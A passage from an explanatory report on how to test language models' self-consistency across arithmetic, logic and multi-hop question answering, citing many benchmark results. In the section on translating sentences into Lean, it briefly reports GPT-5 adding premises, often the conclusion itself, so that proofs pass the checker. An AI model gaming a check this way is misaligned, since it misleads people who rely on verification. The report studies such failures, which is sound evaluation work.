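| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | below 0.65 |
| Counts over two cities | Counts over five cities | 0.57 |
| Counts over five cities | Counts over five cities | 0.82 |

The probe trained on one-step sums worked very well on simple facts, so some signals carry over from arithmetic to recall. The probes did much worse when the number of steps increased, even within arithmetic. The failure on counting is more informative than the failure on three-step sums, because a probe trained on five-city counts reached 0.82 on new ones. The model therefore represented whether those statements were true, but not in the direction that worked for two cities. The model may not have worked out the answers to three-step sums, since even a probe trained on them scored only 0.59 when a prompt asked whether the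 statement was correct.

The probe trained on two-step sums did poorly on simple facts when the prompt contained no instructions, but it scored 0.96 when the prompt asked the model to assess the statement. An apparent failure to carry over can therefore depend on the wording of the prompt.

Poulis and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading models. They used probes to read the numbers at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and didn't study the models' answers. Harder statements were also longer, which may have affected the probes. The results give a reason not to assume that success on one-step arithmetic extends even to longer arithmetic, but they don't show that a consistency check would fail on multi-step sums.

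### Training on code and testing on mathematics

If training on one task improves performance on another, the two probably require some of the same abilities. Qin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, to predict the output of Python programs. The model divides a program into blocks and writes the values of the variables after each one. Training rewards it for each block that matches the real execution, up to the first mistake, and for the final answer only if every block is right. Because the reward depends on the real execution, the model can't earn it merely by agreeing with itself.

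Accuracy on three tests of Python output prediction rose from 70.4% for the original model, using the best prompt the researchers tried, to 82.6% for the trained model. They then tested the trained model on other tasks without further training.

| New task | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +5.3 |
| Output prediction in 17 other programming languages | +3.1 |
| Other questions about what a program does | +0.6 |
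| Writing programs | +0.1 |

Similarity of subject was again a poor predictor of what would carry over. The gain was larger on mathematics than on other questions about running programs, and two of the five tests in that group got worse, including one that asks which line runs next.

The gain in mathematics looks less secure when broken down by test set. Most of it comes from two of the five sets. One is the 2024 AIME, where a ten-point rise means three more correct answers out of 30. The other is MATH, where the score rose by 12.6 points, but by only about two on MATH-500, a sample of the same problems. The original model also scored about 12 points higher on the sample than on the full set, which suggests that the two tests used different prompts or different ways of extracting answers. Some of the gain on MATH may therefore reflect answers that were easier to extract automatically.

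Even if the whole gain is real, it shows only that an ability carried over. Qin and colleagues measured whether the trained model solved more maths problems. They did not measure whether its agreement with itself had become a better sign of a right answer, so their result doesn't show that a consistency check carried over.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to testing that. It describes a model that learned to give well-calibrated confidence scores from mathematics alone. The model knew very few of the answers on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, but its confidence scores were much better calibrated than before training and rivalled those of leading models of the time. Because a model that gets nearly everything wrong can look well calibrated by always stating low confidence, the researchers also measured how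 well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, which depends less on accuracy. The model did well on that too. A second version of the method, which took its confidence from a separate part of the training system, carried over less well.

Biases can carry over as well. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models judging an answer are more confident in it when the prompt presents it as their own than when it appears to come from the user. The researchers first found this bias on multiple-choice questions, then again on grade-school maths (confidence up to 19.5% higher), questions about common misconceptions (up to 10.9%) and factual questions without answer options (up to 19.6%). A tester who finds this bias on arithmetic has good reason to look for it elsewhere.

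### What a computed result supports

One counterexample from arithmetic is enough to refute a claim about every subject. If someone claims that any answer a model gives five times in a row is right, one multiplication problem to which it gives the same wrong answer five times in a row disproves this, provided the computed answer is correct.

The counterexample does not show that the check fails on other subjects. Wu and colleagues' check works well on short factual questions, but someone who had tried it only on statistics questions would have dismissed it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a similar contrast for stated confidence. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were poorly calibrated on mathematics and logic but better on trivia, so a test on mathematics alone would have made their confidence look less useful than it was.

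Success on computed tasks supports using the check on another task only if the tester has shown that the two tasks are alike in the four respects above. The tester can easily count the possible answers, read a sample of the paraphrases, and note how many steps the questions require. Measuring how often the model repeats its wrong answers takes more work, because someone must first identify which answers are wrong. Estimating this rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 wrong answers, so a tester whose model is right 80% of the time needs about 500 questions with known answers.

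Once the tester has those 500 labelled questions, they are better evidence than any number of multiplication problems. Arithmetic and code are most useful before then, because the tester can try many checks on them at almost no cost, then pay for labelled questions to test only the checks that look promising.

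## Why logic needs its own tests

Much of formal logic is as computable as arithmetic. For example, a truth table for the rule "If the alarm is set, the light is on" lists every combination of true and false for its two parts and shows which of them satisfy the rule.

| Alarm set | Light on | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes |

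A conclusion follows from a set of premises if it is true in every row of the truth table where all the premises are true. The table doubles in length with each new statement, so for larger problems testers use solvers, which are programs that search for a combination of truth values that satisfies all the rules without writing out every row. Proof checkers such as Lean verify each step of a written proof.

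In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) used a solver to confirm that each of 62,231 puzzles, including sudoku, has exactly one solution. Another program checks individual moves, and models did much better when they could use it. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 solved 20.2% of 84 puzzles in a single reply and 56.0% when it could make moves and check them.

For puzzles like these, logic is another source of computed ground truth. Questions in ordinary language are harder to score because someone has to decide what the sentences mean before running a solver.

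### Valid arguments with false conclusions

The argument "All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. Therefore penguins can fly" is valid because its conclusion would have to be true if its premises were. The conclusion is false only because the first premise is false. An invalid argument can have a believable conclusion: "All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore some roses fade quickly." This argument is invalid because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips.

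A model may judge such arguments by what it knows about penguins and roses instead of by their form. People do the same, and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites evidence that language models show this bias in several kinds of inference.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measured the bias in 14 models, starting from 40 handwritten syllogisms, short arguments like the two above. It compared accuracy on arguments where logic and common sense agree with accuracy on those where they conflict. Twelve models did better when the two agreed, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. The best models had gaps under 2 points, while the worst had a gap of 46.9, so on short arguments the problem mostly affects weaker models.

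SemEval, a yearly set of shared language-processing tests, included a task of this kind in 2026. Its 960 syllogisms fall into four balanced groups, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), so that validity and believability vary separately. The content effect (CE) is the average of two accuracy gaps, one between valid and invalid arguments and one between plausible and implausible ones. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula that combines it with accuracy:

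score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)).

If accuracy and content effect are both in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy and a content effect of 5 scores 34, while a system with 80% accuracy and no content effect scores 80. A system that always answered "valid" would be right half the time, but its content effect would be 50 and its score about 10. The measure therefore also penalises a preference for one answer regardless of content.

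Validity depends only on form, so replacing "birds" and "penguins" with invented words should leave the answer unchanged. A model that accepts the argument about invented creatures but rejects the one about penguins is inconsistent, and the rules of logic show that the rejection is the mistake. The tester has to ask explicitly whether the argument is valid, because a model can correctly answer both that it is valid and that penguins can't fly.

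### Relations between logical statements

Logic has its own consistency relations, and four of them are common in tests.

| Relation | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A statement and its negation have opposite truth values | Accepting both "The light is on" and "The light is not on" |
| Symmetry | If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A | Changing the verdict when A and B swap places |
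| Transitivity | If P implies Q and Q implies R, then P implies R | Sparrows are birds and birds have feet, but sparrows don't have feet |
| Contraposition | "If P, then Q" is equivalent to "If not Q, then not P" | Accepting the alarm rule but denying that the alarm must be off when the light is off |

The sparrow example comes from an older question-answering model called Macaw. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes it. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) checked symmetry on pairs of mathematical sentences and found that about one in ten contradiction judgements failed it.

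*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tested three model families and found that larger models were often less consistent on transitivity than smaller ones. The researchers warn against concluding that larger models reason worse overall, since they may only spread their probabilities differently across related statements.

For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each. One question is whether the ground is wet, given the rule "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" and the fact that it is raining. The reformulations include the contrapositive of the rule, a double negation ("Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?") and a passive version as a control. The models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined".

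| Model | Original question right (%) | All five versions right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 |

Gu and Chen call the last column family consistency, but it also requires correctness, so a model that gave matching wrong answers to all five versions would count as inconsistent. Subtraction still gives an estimate of the real contradictions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 346 of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right on only 211 of them, so it contradicted its own right answer on the other 135, or 39%.

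Most of these contradictions came from logical changes. GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and the reformulation right for 98.7% of the passive versions, 84.6% of the double negations and 72.4% of the contrapositives. A few contradictions may come from ambiguous English rather than logic. When the ground is wet, the expected answer to "Is the ground not wet?" is "No", but in everyday speech "No" could also mean "No, it isn't wet."

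### What "unknown" means

Most logic questions have only two or three possible answers, so wrong answers often match by chance. Repeated agreement is even weaker evidence of correctness when a model defaults to one answer. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) asked eight models whether a given set of facts and rules proves a statement. The programming language Prolog can compute the answer. When the proof needed more than ten steps, accuracy fell towards chance, largely because the models increasingly answered "unprovable". Some of their explanations wrongly listed facts as missing.

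Whether "unknown" is the right answer can depend on a convention. Suppose the only stated fact is that Anna is a nurse, and the question is whether Ben is. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the facts don't establish is false, so the answer is no. Under the open-world assumption, the facts may be incomplete, so the answer is unknown. ProofWriter, a widely used set of such problems, comes in both versions. The prompts in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) allow only "True" and "False" for the closed-world version and add "Uncertain" for the open-world one.

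Once the tester has chosen the open-world convention, a solver can compute the label exactly. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) gives the standard definitions for premises P and a statement Q, where ⊨ means "logically implies" and ¬ means "not":

- entailed: P ⊨ Q
- contradicted: P ⊨ ¬Q
- unknown: neither holds

The solver looks for one situation in which the premises and Q are all true, and another in which the premises are true and Q is false. If it finds both, the answer is unknown.

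Models can also overuse the label "Cannot be determined". On Gu and Chen's 250 questions about "all" and "some", GPT-5.4 gave this answer 5 times without reasoning and 119 times with high reasoning, and it was wrong every time according to the answer key. This is why reasoning didn't raise GPT-5.4's overall score, even though it helped with nested negations.

A difference in logical convention could explain part of this result. "All the guests were late" implies "Some guest was late" only if there were any guests. Traditional logic assumes there were, but modern logic doesn't. If some of the questions depend on that assumption, "Cannot be determined" would be a defensible answer to them.

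### A conditional read backwards

Suppose a model reads "If the alarm is set, the light is on" as "If the light is on, the alarm is set." The tester gives it the original rule and one more fact, then asks a question.

| Added fact | Question | Valid answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm is set | Is the light on? | yes | can't tell |
| The light is off | Is the alarm set? | no | can't tell |
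| The light is on | Is the alarm set? | can't tell | yes |
| The alarm is not set | Is the light on? | can't tell | no |

All four answers are wrong and fit the same misreading. The model will probably repeat them if the tester writes "Whenever the alarm is set, the light is on" or "The light is on every time the alarm is set", because it can reverse those sentences in the same way.

Contraposition doesn't expose the mistake either. The contrapositive of the original rule is "If the light is off, the alarm is not set." The model reverses this to "If the alarm is not set, the light is off", which is equivalent to the rule it was already using, so its four answers stay the same.

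The rule holds and the light is on only in the first and third rows of the truth table. The alarm is set in the first row but not in the third, so the light doesn't show whether the alarm is set, and the third row is a counterexample to the model's "yes".

A model that reads "if" as "if and only if" is harder to catch. It answers the first two questions correctly and gets only the last two wrong. It would get full marks on a test that contained only valid inferences, so a tester needs to include conclusions that don't follow.

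### Turning sentences into formulas

The truth table refutes the model only if the formula captures the sentence's meaning. "If you mow the lawn, I'll pay you ten pounds" has the same form as the alarm rule, but most people would take it to mean that they won't be paid if they don't mow the lawn. A solver can't determine which meaning the speaker intended, so someone has to decide.

Proof checkers have the same limit. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 English logic problems into Lean and prove the answers. Lean checks whether a proof follows from the translated premises, but not whether the translation is faithful. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" in the conclusion as a design that Max adores, and Lean accepted the resulting proof of a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues list reversed conditionals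 among the translation errors to look for.

No systematic attempt to cheat was found when a model translated and proved a problem in a single pass. When the translation was fixed before the proof was requested, GPT-5 added a premise in 107 of 909 runs. A language model reviewed 105 of these cases and judged that in 59 of them the added premise was the conclusion itself.

People also make translation errors. *HyperLogic* (2026), from Fudan University and Tencent, cites an audit which found that 42.5% of the formulas in FOLIO, a set of human-written logic problems, were wrong. Correcting the labels changed models' measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points.

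*HyperLogic* aimed for more reliable answers in its own benchmark of difficult problems in Chinese. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each translated every problem into formulas, and solvers computed the answers. A human expert reviewed both translations even when their answers agreed, because two models can misread a sentence in the same way. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Base set, all parts right (%) | Hard set, answering directly (%) | Hard set, able to run code (%) |
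|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.6 | 13.7 | 40.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.2 | 15.6 | 55.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.9 | 4.0 | 41.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.5 | 12.0 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8 | 9.3 | 26.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 45.6 | 3.0 | 20.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 44.6 | 5.0 | 26.0 |

The problems in the hard set involve too many combinations for a model to work through in its reply. Letting the models write code and use solvers helped all of them, but none reached 60%, even with the modelling software that produced the reference answers. A program for these problems depends on a correct translation of the rules, unlike one that counts zeros and ones. Some failures may also have come from searches that took too long.

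The scores still depend partly on models' judgement. DeepSeek V4 Pro decided whether each answer matched the reference. The two models that scored best on the base set also translated the problems, so any shared misreading that the expert missed would count in their favour.

Older benchmarks can no longer separate leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored between 98.5% and 100% on ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles. On FOLIO, all three scored about 85%. Given the audit, some of the answers marked wrong may reflect errors in the answer key.

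### Dates, maps and family trees

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* tests transitivity on a larger scale, using the order of dates, positions on a map and family relationships. Suppose a model says that Ada was born before Ben, Ben before Cleo, and Cleo before Ada. No birth order fits all three answers. If each answer is drawn as an arrow from the earlier person to the later one, the contradiction appears as a loop.

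The researchers asked 12 models about every pair of objects in a set, in both directions. They then looked for the order that fits the most answers and counted the answers that run against it. For N objects, the inconsistency score is

answers against the best order / (N(N − 1)/2).

The divisor is half the number of answers, because either an order or its reverse must fit at least half of them. For 20 objects there are 380 answers, so a score of 14.7% means that 28 answers, or 7% of the total, break the best order. Finding that order exactly can take too long, so the researchers approximate it, which may overstate the inconsistency.

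If the prompt gives enough information to determine the whole order, the researchers instead define the score as the share of answers that contradict that order, which is an ordinary error rate. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, but several map scores are well above that, so they may have used the first formula for the maps too.

| Model | Ancient figures, birth order (%) | US cities, east–west (%) | Invented map, coordinates given (%) | Invented map, chain of directions (%) | Family tree (%) |
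|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 72.7 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.9 | 82.2 | 59.5 | 76.2 | 68.6 |

The invented map has 20 points. GPT-4o made no mistakes when the prompt listed each point's coordinates. When the prompt gave only each point's position relative to the one before, the model had to add up a chain of steps, and its score, where higher is worse, rose to 72.7%. The family tree has 11 people in four generations, and most of the mistakes involved in-laws or a person's sex. DeepSeek-R1 called the same person one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the numbers don't describe current models.

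Many models compared negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°, incorrectly. All the US cities have negative longitudes, so a model that always made this mistake would exactly reverse their east-west order and still get a perfect inconsistency score of 0%. The high scores in the table come from models that make such mistakes only some of the time.

The researchers treat agreement with the facts, which they call "reality-alignment", as a separate requirement from coherence. In their example, a model that places every country at the North Pole and gives each the same tiny area would be coherent but useless.

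They also tried two ways of repairing inconsistent answers. One reverses the answers that run against the estimated order. The other gives each object a position x on a line and, for every claim that object i comes before object j, adds a penalty of

max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ),

which is zero only if j is at least one unit after i. Software then moves the objects to reduce the total penalty. When the researchers took the true positions of the US states and reversed a few of the relations at random, this method recovered almost the whole order.

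Random reversals are the easiest errors to repair because the correct answers outnumber them. Neither method would change answers that form a consistent but wrong order, as in the longitude example. One of the paper's illustrations shows an order of birth dates that fits most of a model's answers but has two people the wrong way round.

### A correct label without a valid proof

A true-or-false label is easy to guess, so a tester may also ask for a proof. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained small open models on logical statements with proofs in Lean and tested them on statements that need longer proofs. A model writes its proof, including any dead ends, then labels the statement true or false. In a separate check, they ran Lean on 100 outputs from one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for each of four kinds of statement.

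| Kind of statement | Correct label (%) | Correct label, every step accepted (%) | Valid proof (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connectives | 86 | 72 | 19 |
| Only "if … then" | 59 | 23 | 1 |
| Finding a statement in a list | 95 | 86 | 32 |
| Pigeonhole problems | 48 | 30 | 0 |

(Pigeonhole problems ask whether some hole must hold two pigeons.)

The last column makes the model's results look worse than they are, because a false statement has no proof. Only 82 of the 400 statements were true, and the model proved 52 of those 82. When the model labels a statement false, Lean can check the steps the model tried but can't certify from them that no proof exists.

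The model labelled 32 of the list statements true and proved all of them. It labelled 37 of the "if … then" statements true but proved only one. A tester who saw only the labels could not tell that the model's "true" was reliable for list statements and nearly worthless for "if … then" statements. These results come from one trained copy of the model for each kind of statement, so the exact rates may not hold for other copies, let alone for leading models.

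Writing out a proof can lower accuracy. On the pigeonhole problems in the main experiment, models of the same size averaged 83.4% when they gave only a label and 36.6% when they wrote a proof first. About half of the outputs with proofs never reached a label. But 86.8% of the longer pigeonhole statements were false, so a program that always answered "false" would have beaten both. The label-only models weren't doing that, since they recognised all the true statements in the sample, but accuracy alone couldn't have ruled it out.

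Testers can also use proofs to compare what a model writes with what it accepts. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on writing, checking and completing proofs in a simple formal notation that a program can check. Even the strongest models often wrote proofs containing a wrong step, then rejected the same step when they saw it on its own. The two responses contradict each other, and the proof checker shows that the rejection was correct.

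## Why multi-hop question answering needs its own tests

A multi-hop question combines two or more facts, and a model must find one before it can look up the next. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi et al., 2021) gives the example "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The first president was Sam Nujoma, and Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him. Each lookup is a hop, and Nujoma is the bridge between them. A solver can confirm that the answer follows from these two facts, but not that the facts are true.

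### Facts taken from records

MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, all assembled from simpler questions about Wikipedia text. The longer questions can branch, as in one that asks when the restaurant chain behind the word "McDonaldization" first opened in the country where Horndean is. A model has to identify McDonald's and England separately before it can look up the date, 1974.

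The answers to such questions usually come from encyclopedias, databases or human annotators. A program can search a database correctly and still return a wrong answer if the record is wrong. Records can also be incomplete. MuSiQue gives 1805 as the answer to a question about when Napoleon occupied Vienna, but he occupied it again in 1809, so a model that answers 1805 in one conversation and 1809 in another is correct both times. Some facts are also disputed. Another MuSiQue question places Aruba in South America, although many atlases place it in North America.

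The correct answer to a multi-hop question can also change over time. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) uses chains that lead from a product to its maker's chief executive, such as from a Nintendo console to Shuntaro Furukawa. That answer will be out of date once Nintendo has a new chief executive.

Small error rates compound over a chain of facts. If 95% of the facts in a database are right and the errors are independent, all four facts behind a four-hop question are right only 81% of the time. Trivedi and colleagues therefore dropped any single-hop question that none of five trained models could answer, assuming its answer was probably wrong. This filter may also have removed some sound but difficult questions.

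*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead relied on ten human annotators, who spent about 300 hours checking 1,172 four-hop questions against Wikipedia. They corrected some and rejected 205.

### A consistent answer about *Frankenstein*

Suppose a model answers that Percy Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. His wife, Mary Shelley, wrote it, but the first edition was anonymous and had a preface by Percy, so the mistake is easy to make.

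| Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Frankenstein*? | Percy Shelley | Mary Shelley |
| Who was Percy Shelley's mother? | Elizabeth Pilfold | Elizabeth Pilfold |
| Who was the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*? | Elizabeth Pilfold | Mary Wollstonecraft |

The consistency relation for a two-hop question requires the answer to the whole question to match the answer to the second hop, asked about the bridge the model named. This model satisfies that relation. If it always confuses the two Shelleys, repeating or paraphrasing the questions won't expose the error either. A tester who checked only the question about Percy's mother would also find no error, because the model's answer to that question is true.

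An anchor on either the author or the final answer exposes the mistake. But a right final answer wouldn't prove that the hops were right, because two people can have the same mother. Mary Wollstonecraft was the mother of both Mary Shelley and Fanny Imlay, so naming Imlay as the author would be a wrong first hop that still led to the right final answer. This can't happen with reversible relations such as doubling.

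### Asking each hop separately

A tester can find where the model goes wrong by asking the question for each hop and the full question in separate conversations. The second-hop question should name the correct bridge entity, Mary Shelley, so that a mistake about the author doesn't affect the answer.

| Author of *Frankenstein* | Mary Shelley's mother | Mother of the author | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
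| right | right | right | The model combines the two facts or remembers the final answer |
| right | right | wrong | It knows both facts but fails to combine them |
| wrong | right | wrong | It has the author wrong |
| right | wrong | wrong | It has the mother wrong |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | It has both facts wrong |
| wrong | right | right | It remembers the final answer, guesses it, or names an author with the same mother |
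| right | wrong | right | It remembers or guesses the final answer |
| wrong | wrong | right | It remembers or guesses the final answer, or two mistakes cancel out |

A model could correctly answer "Who was the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*?" without using either hop, by remembering a text that describes Wollstonecraft in those words. A tester who scored only final answers would not notice if the model was wrong about who wrote the book.

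The wrong answer often indicates where the model went wrong. "Elizabeth Pilfold" suggests that the model took Percy to be the author, while "Mary Shelley" suggests that it stopped at the bridge. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that stopping at the bridge was a typical error of three small models. For example, a model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country would answer "Denmark".

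Asking each question once isn't enough for a firm diagnosis, because the model may guess a hop correctly or make a random slip. *Composition Collapse* (2026) counts a model's answer to the combined question only if the model reliably knows the separate facts. This rule excluded 15% to 44% of the cases that a looser test would have accepted.

Gu and colleagues applied per-hop diagnosis to the 967 questions that passed their review. Each question has four answer options and at least one step that involves numbers. In the table, the last hop has the same options and the same right answer as the whole question, but its prompt includes answers to the earlier hops.

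| Model | Whole question (%) | Last hop (%) | Whole question, step by step (%) | Last hop, step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 66.1 | 70.8 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4 | 68.5 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9 | 66.2 | 72.6 | 78.4 |

Even when the models got all four hops right separately, they answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly when they didn't write out the steps. Writing out the steps added 21.9 points. It added nothing when three of the four hops were wrong, which suggests that written reasoning helped the models combine facts they knew but couldn't supply facts they lacked.

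The last hop was the hardest for every model. Only a small share of the errors on it came from wrong answers to earlier hops. Without written steps, the models got it wrong 33.0% of the time when they had to use their own earlier answers and 28.3% when the prompt supplied the correct ones. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning becomes more fragile later in a chain. A simpler explanation is that the last questions were harder in themselves. For example, to name the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, a model has to subtract as well as recall a fact.

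Open answers to such questions are also difficult to check, because names have several forms. When Claude reasoned step by step, its accuracy rose by 18 points with four options to choose from, but its share of exact matches without them fell from 20.7% to 14.8%. The string comparison probably rejected some correct answers.

### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues gave the name "compositionality gap" to the case where a model knows both facts but gets the combined question wrong. They had tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models with two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. As a rate, the gap is

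(both hops right, whole question wrong) / (both hops right).

Qwen3-1.7B, one of the small models that gave the bridge entity as the final answer, got both hops right on all 20 of its test chains but answered only 12 of the combined questions correctly, a gap of 40%. With a different phrasing, it answered 14 correctly, and the gap fell to 30%.

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap again in 2025. They showed each model ten examples of a task and then gave it a new input. In one task, the input was a book title and the answer was the author's year of birth. In another, the model had to add 100 to a number and double the result. They averaged the gap over these two tasks and two others, using 100 items per task.

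Larger models generally had smaller gaps. The gap fell from 72% for the smallest version of Llama 3 to 39% for the largest, but the instruction-trained version with 405 billion parameters did no better than the version with 70 billion. Models that could reason before answering had smaller gaps than comparable models that couldn't. DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and o4-mini had one of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

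These averages include arithmetic and translation, so they aren't rates for factual questions. They also aren't directly comparable with the 2022 results, which came from questions in ordinary sentences. But they show that the gap can occur even when every answer is computable. A tester can't assume that a model will add and double correctly in a single question because it does each correctly on its own.

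Different training methods can also leave models with similar knowledge but different abilities to combine it. *Composition Collapse* compares a model trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers with one trained to imitate the first model's reasoning traces. The two models knew the individual facts about equally well, but their scores on combining those facts differed by 47 points.

### Right answers by shortcuts

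A model can answer many multi-hop questions without making all the hops. HotpotQA, a widely used collection of two-hop questions, supplies paragraphs with each question. One question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The author is Kurt Vonnegut, but a model doesn't need to find that out, because the paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel. Trivedi and colleagues cite three studies from 2019 and 2020 that found such shortcuts in existing collections.

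Making questions longer doesn't stop a model from taking shortcuts. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, independently, it completes k hops with probability pᵏ. But if it can get the last hop right with probability r without knowing the bridge (the answer to the previous hop), it can skip all the earlier hops. With p = 0.8 and four hops, working through every hop succeeds 41% of the time. A shortcut with r = 0.5 succeeds more often, and adding more hops doesn't lower its success rate.

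MuSiQue removed the bridge from the second hop of each pair and had a trained model answer what was left. In the *Frankenstein* example, this would leave "Who was ___'s mother?" MuSiQue discarded the pair if the model could still find the answer in the supplied paragraphs, or if a model could answer the first hop without reading them. A model limited to single hops scored about 30 points lower on the resulting questions than on earlier collections.

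Multiple-choice options can let a model skip hops that a question was meant to require. One question in Omanic requires identifying the author of the play *Candida* (George Bernard Shaw), then his country of citizenship (Ireland), then the political party there that was founded a certain number of years before 1968. The options are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin. Anyone who recognises these as Irish parties can skip the first two hops.

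Models may also skip the intermediate answer when they answer from memory. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the internal activity of Llama 3 3B on questions it got right. They could detect the English opposite in the middle layers when the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, but they could find no sign of the director when it gave the birth year of a film's director. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate answer was present, so skipping it isn't necessarily a fault. But a right answer to the whole question doesn't show that the model used the separate facts.

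### Combining facts without written steps

Researchers can rule out the possibility that a model is recalling an answer from memory by teaching it invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about fictional couples, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. To teach the models the task, they also trained them on two-hop questions about 450 such sets of facts. They then tested the models with questions such as where Russ's spouse was born, using 243 sets whose facts the models had learned only separately.

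The models recalled the separate facts and usually answered correctly when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance.

One possible cause is that the model stores the facts in the wrong order. A model works through its layers in sequence, so it has to find Hay before it reaches the layer that holds Hay's birthplace. If the facts were in random layers, the order would be right about half the time. Balesni and colleagues forced Llama 3 8B to store marriages in earlier layers than birthplaces, and it still failed.

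The models succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also often succeeded when one of the facts was real. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, suggest why a model can know both facts and still fail a two-hop question. They trained a small model from scratch on artificial facts. The model saw every fact separately and some of them in two-hop questions too. It could answer a new two-hop question if it had already seen that question's second fact used as a second hop. Otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance, even though it knew the fact.

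The model had found the bridge, the answer to the first hop, by the fifth of its eight layers, but it had trouble with the second hop. In a one-hop question, the lower layers find the answer, so the upper layers learn only to pass it on. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, but they never learned to retrieve that fact. A model that ran the same four layers twice could use the same lookup for both hops, and it answered all types of two-hop question much better.

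Other recent papers also report that knowing the facts isn't enough to answer multi-hop questions. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that the second hop is the bottleneck and that increasing model size alone doesn't remove it. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models answered one-hop questions almost perfectly but scored at chance on two- and three-hop questions, whatever their size.

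Results at chance level come from artificial training, and models do much better on real facts that appeared in many contexts during training. A tester should therefore report whether a model could write out its steps and where it learned the facts.

### Fictional worlds with computed answers

If the facts come from a generated world, a program can compute the answer to a multi-hop question. Changing a few real facts is less reliable, because other facts may depend on them. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė et al., 2025) gives the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025, after which a tester would also have to remove the statement in Beethoven's article that the two might have met in 1787.

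PhantomWiki generates a new world for each test. It creates family trees and friendships, then gives each person a date of birth, a job and a hobby. Fixed templates turn these facts into short articles, which are the only information the model gets about the world. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the articles instead, it introduced factual errors.

A set of grammar rules produces questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" The same rules produce a Prolog query, which finds every person who fits:

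nephew(X2, Y), friend(X1, X2), hobby(X1, "birdwatching").

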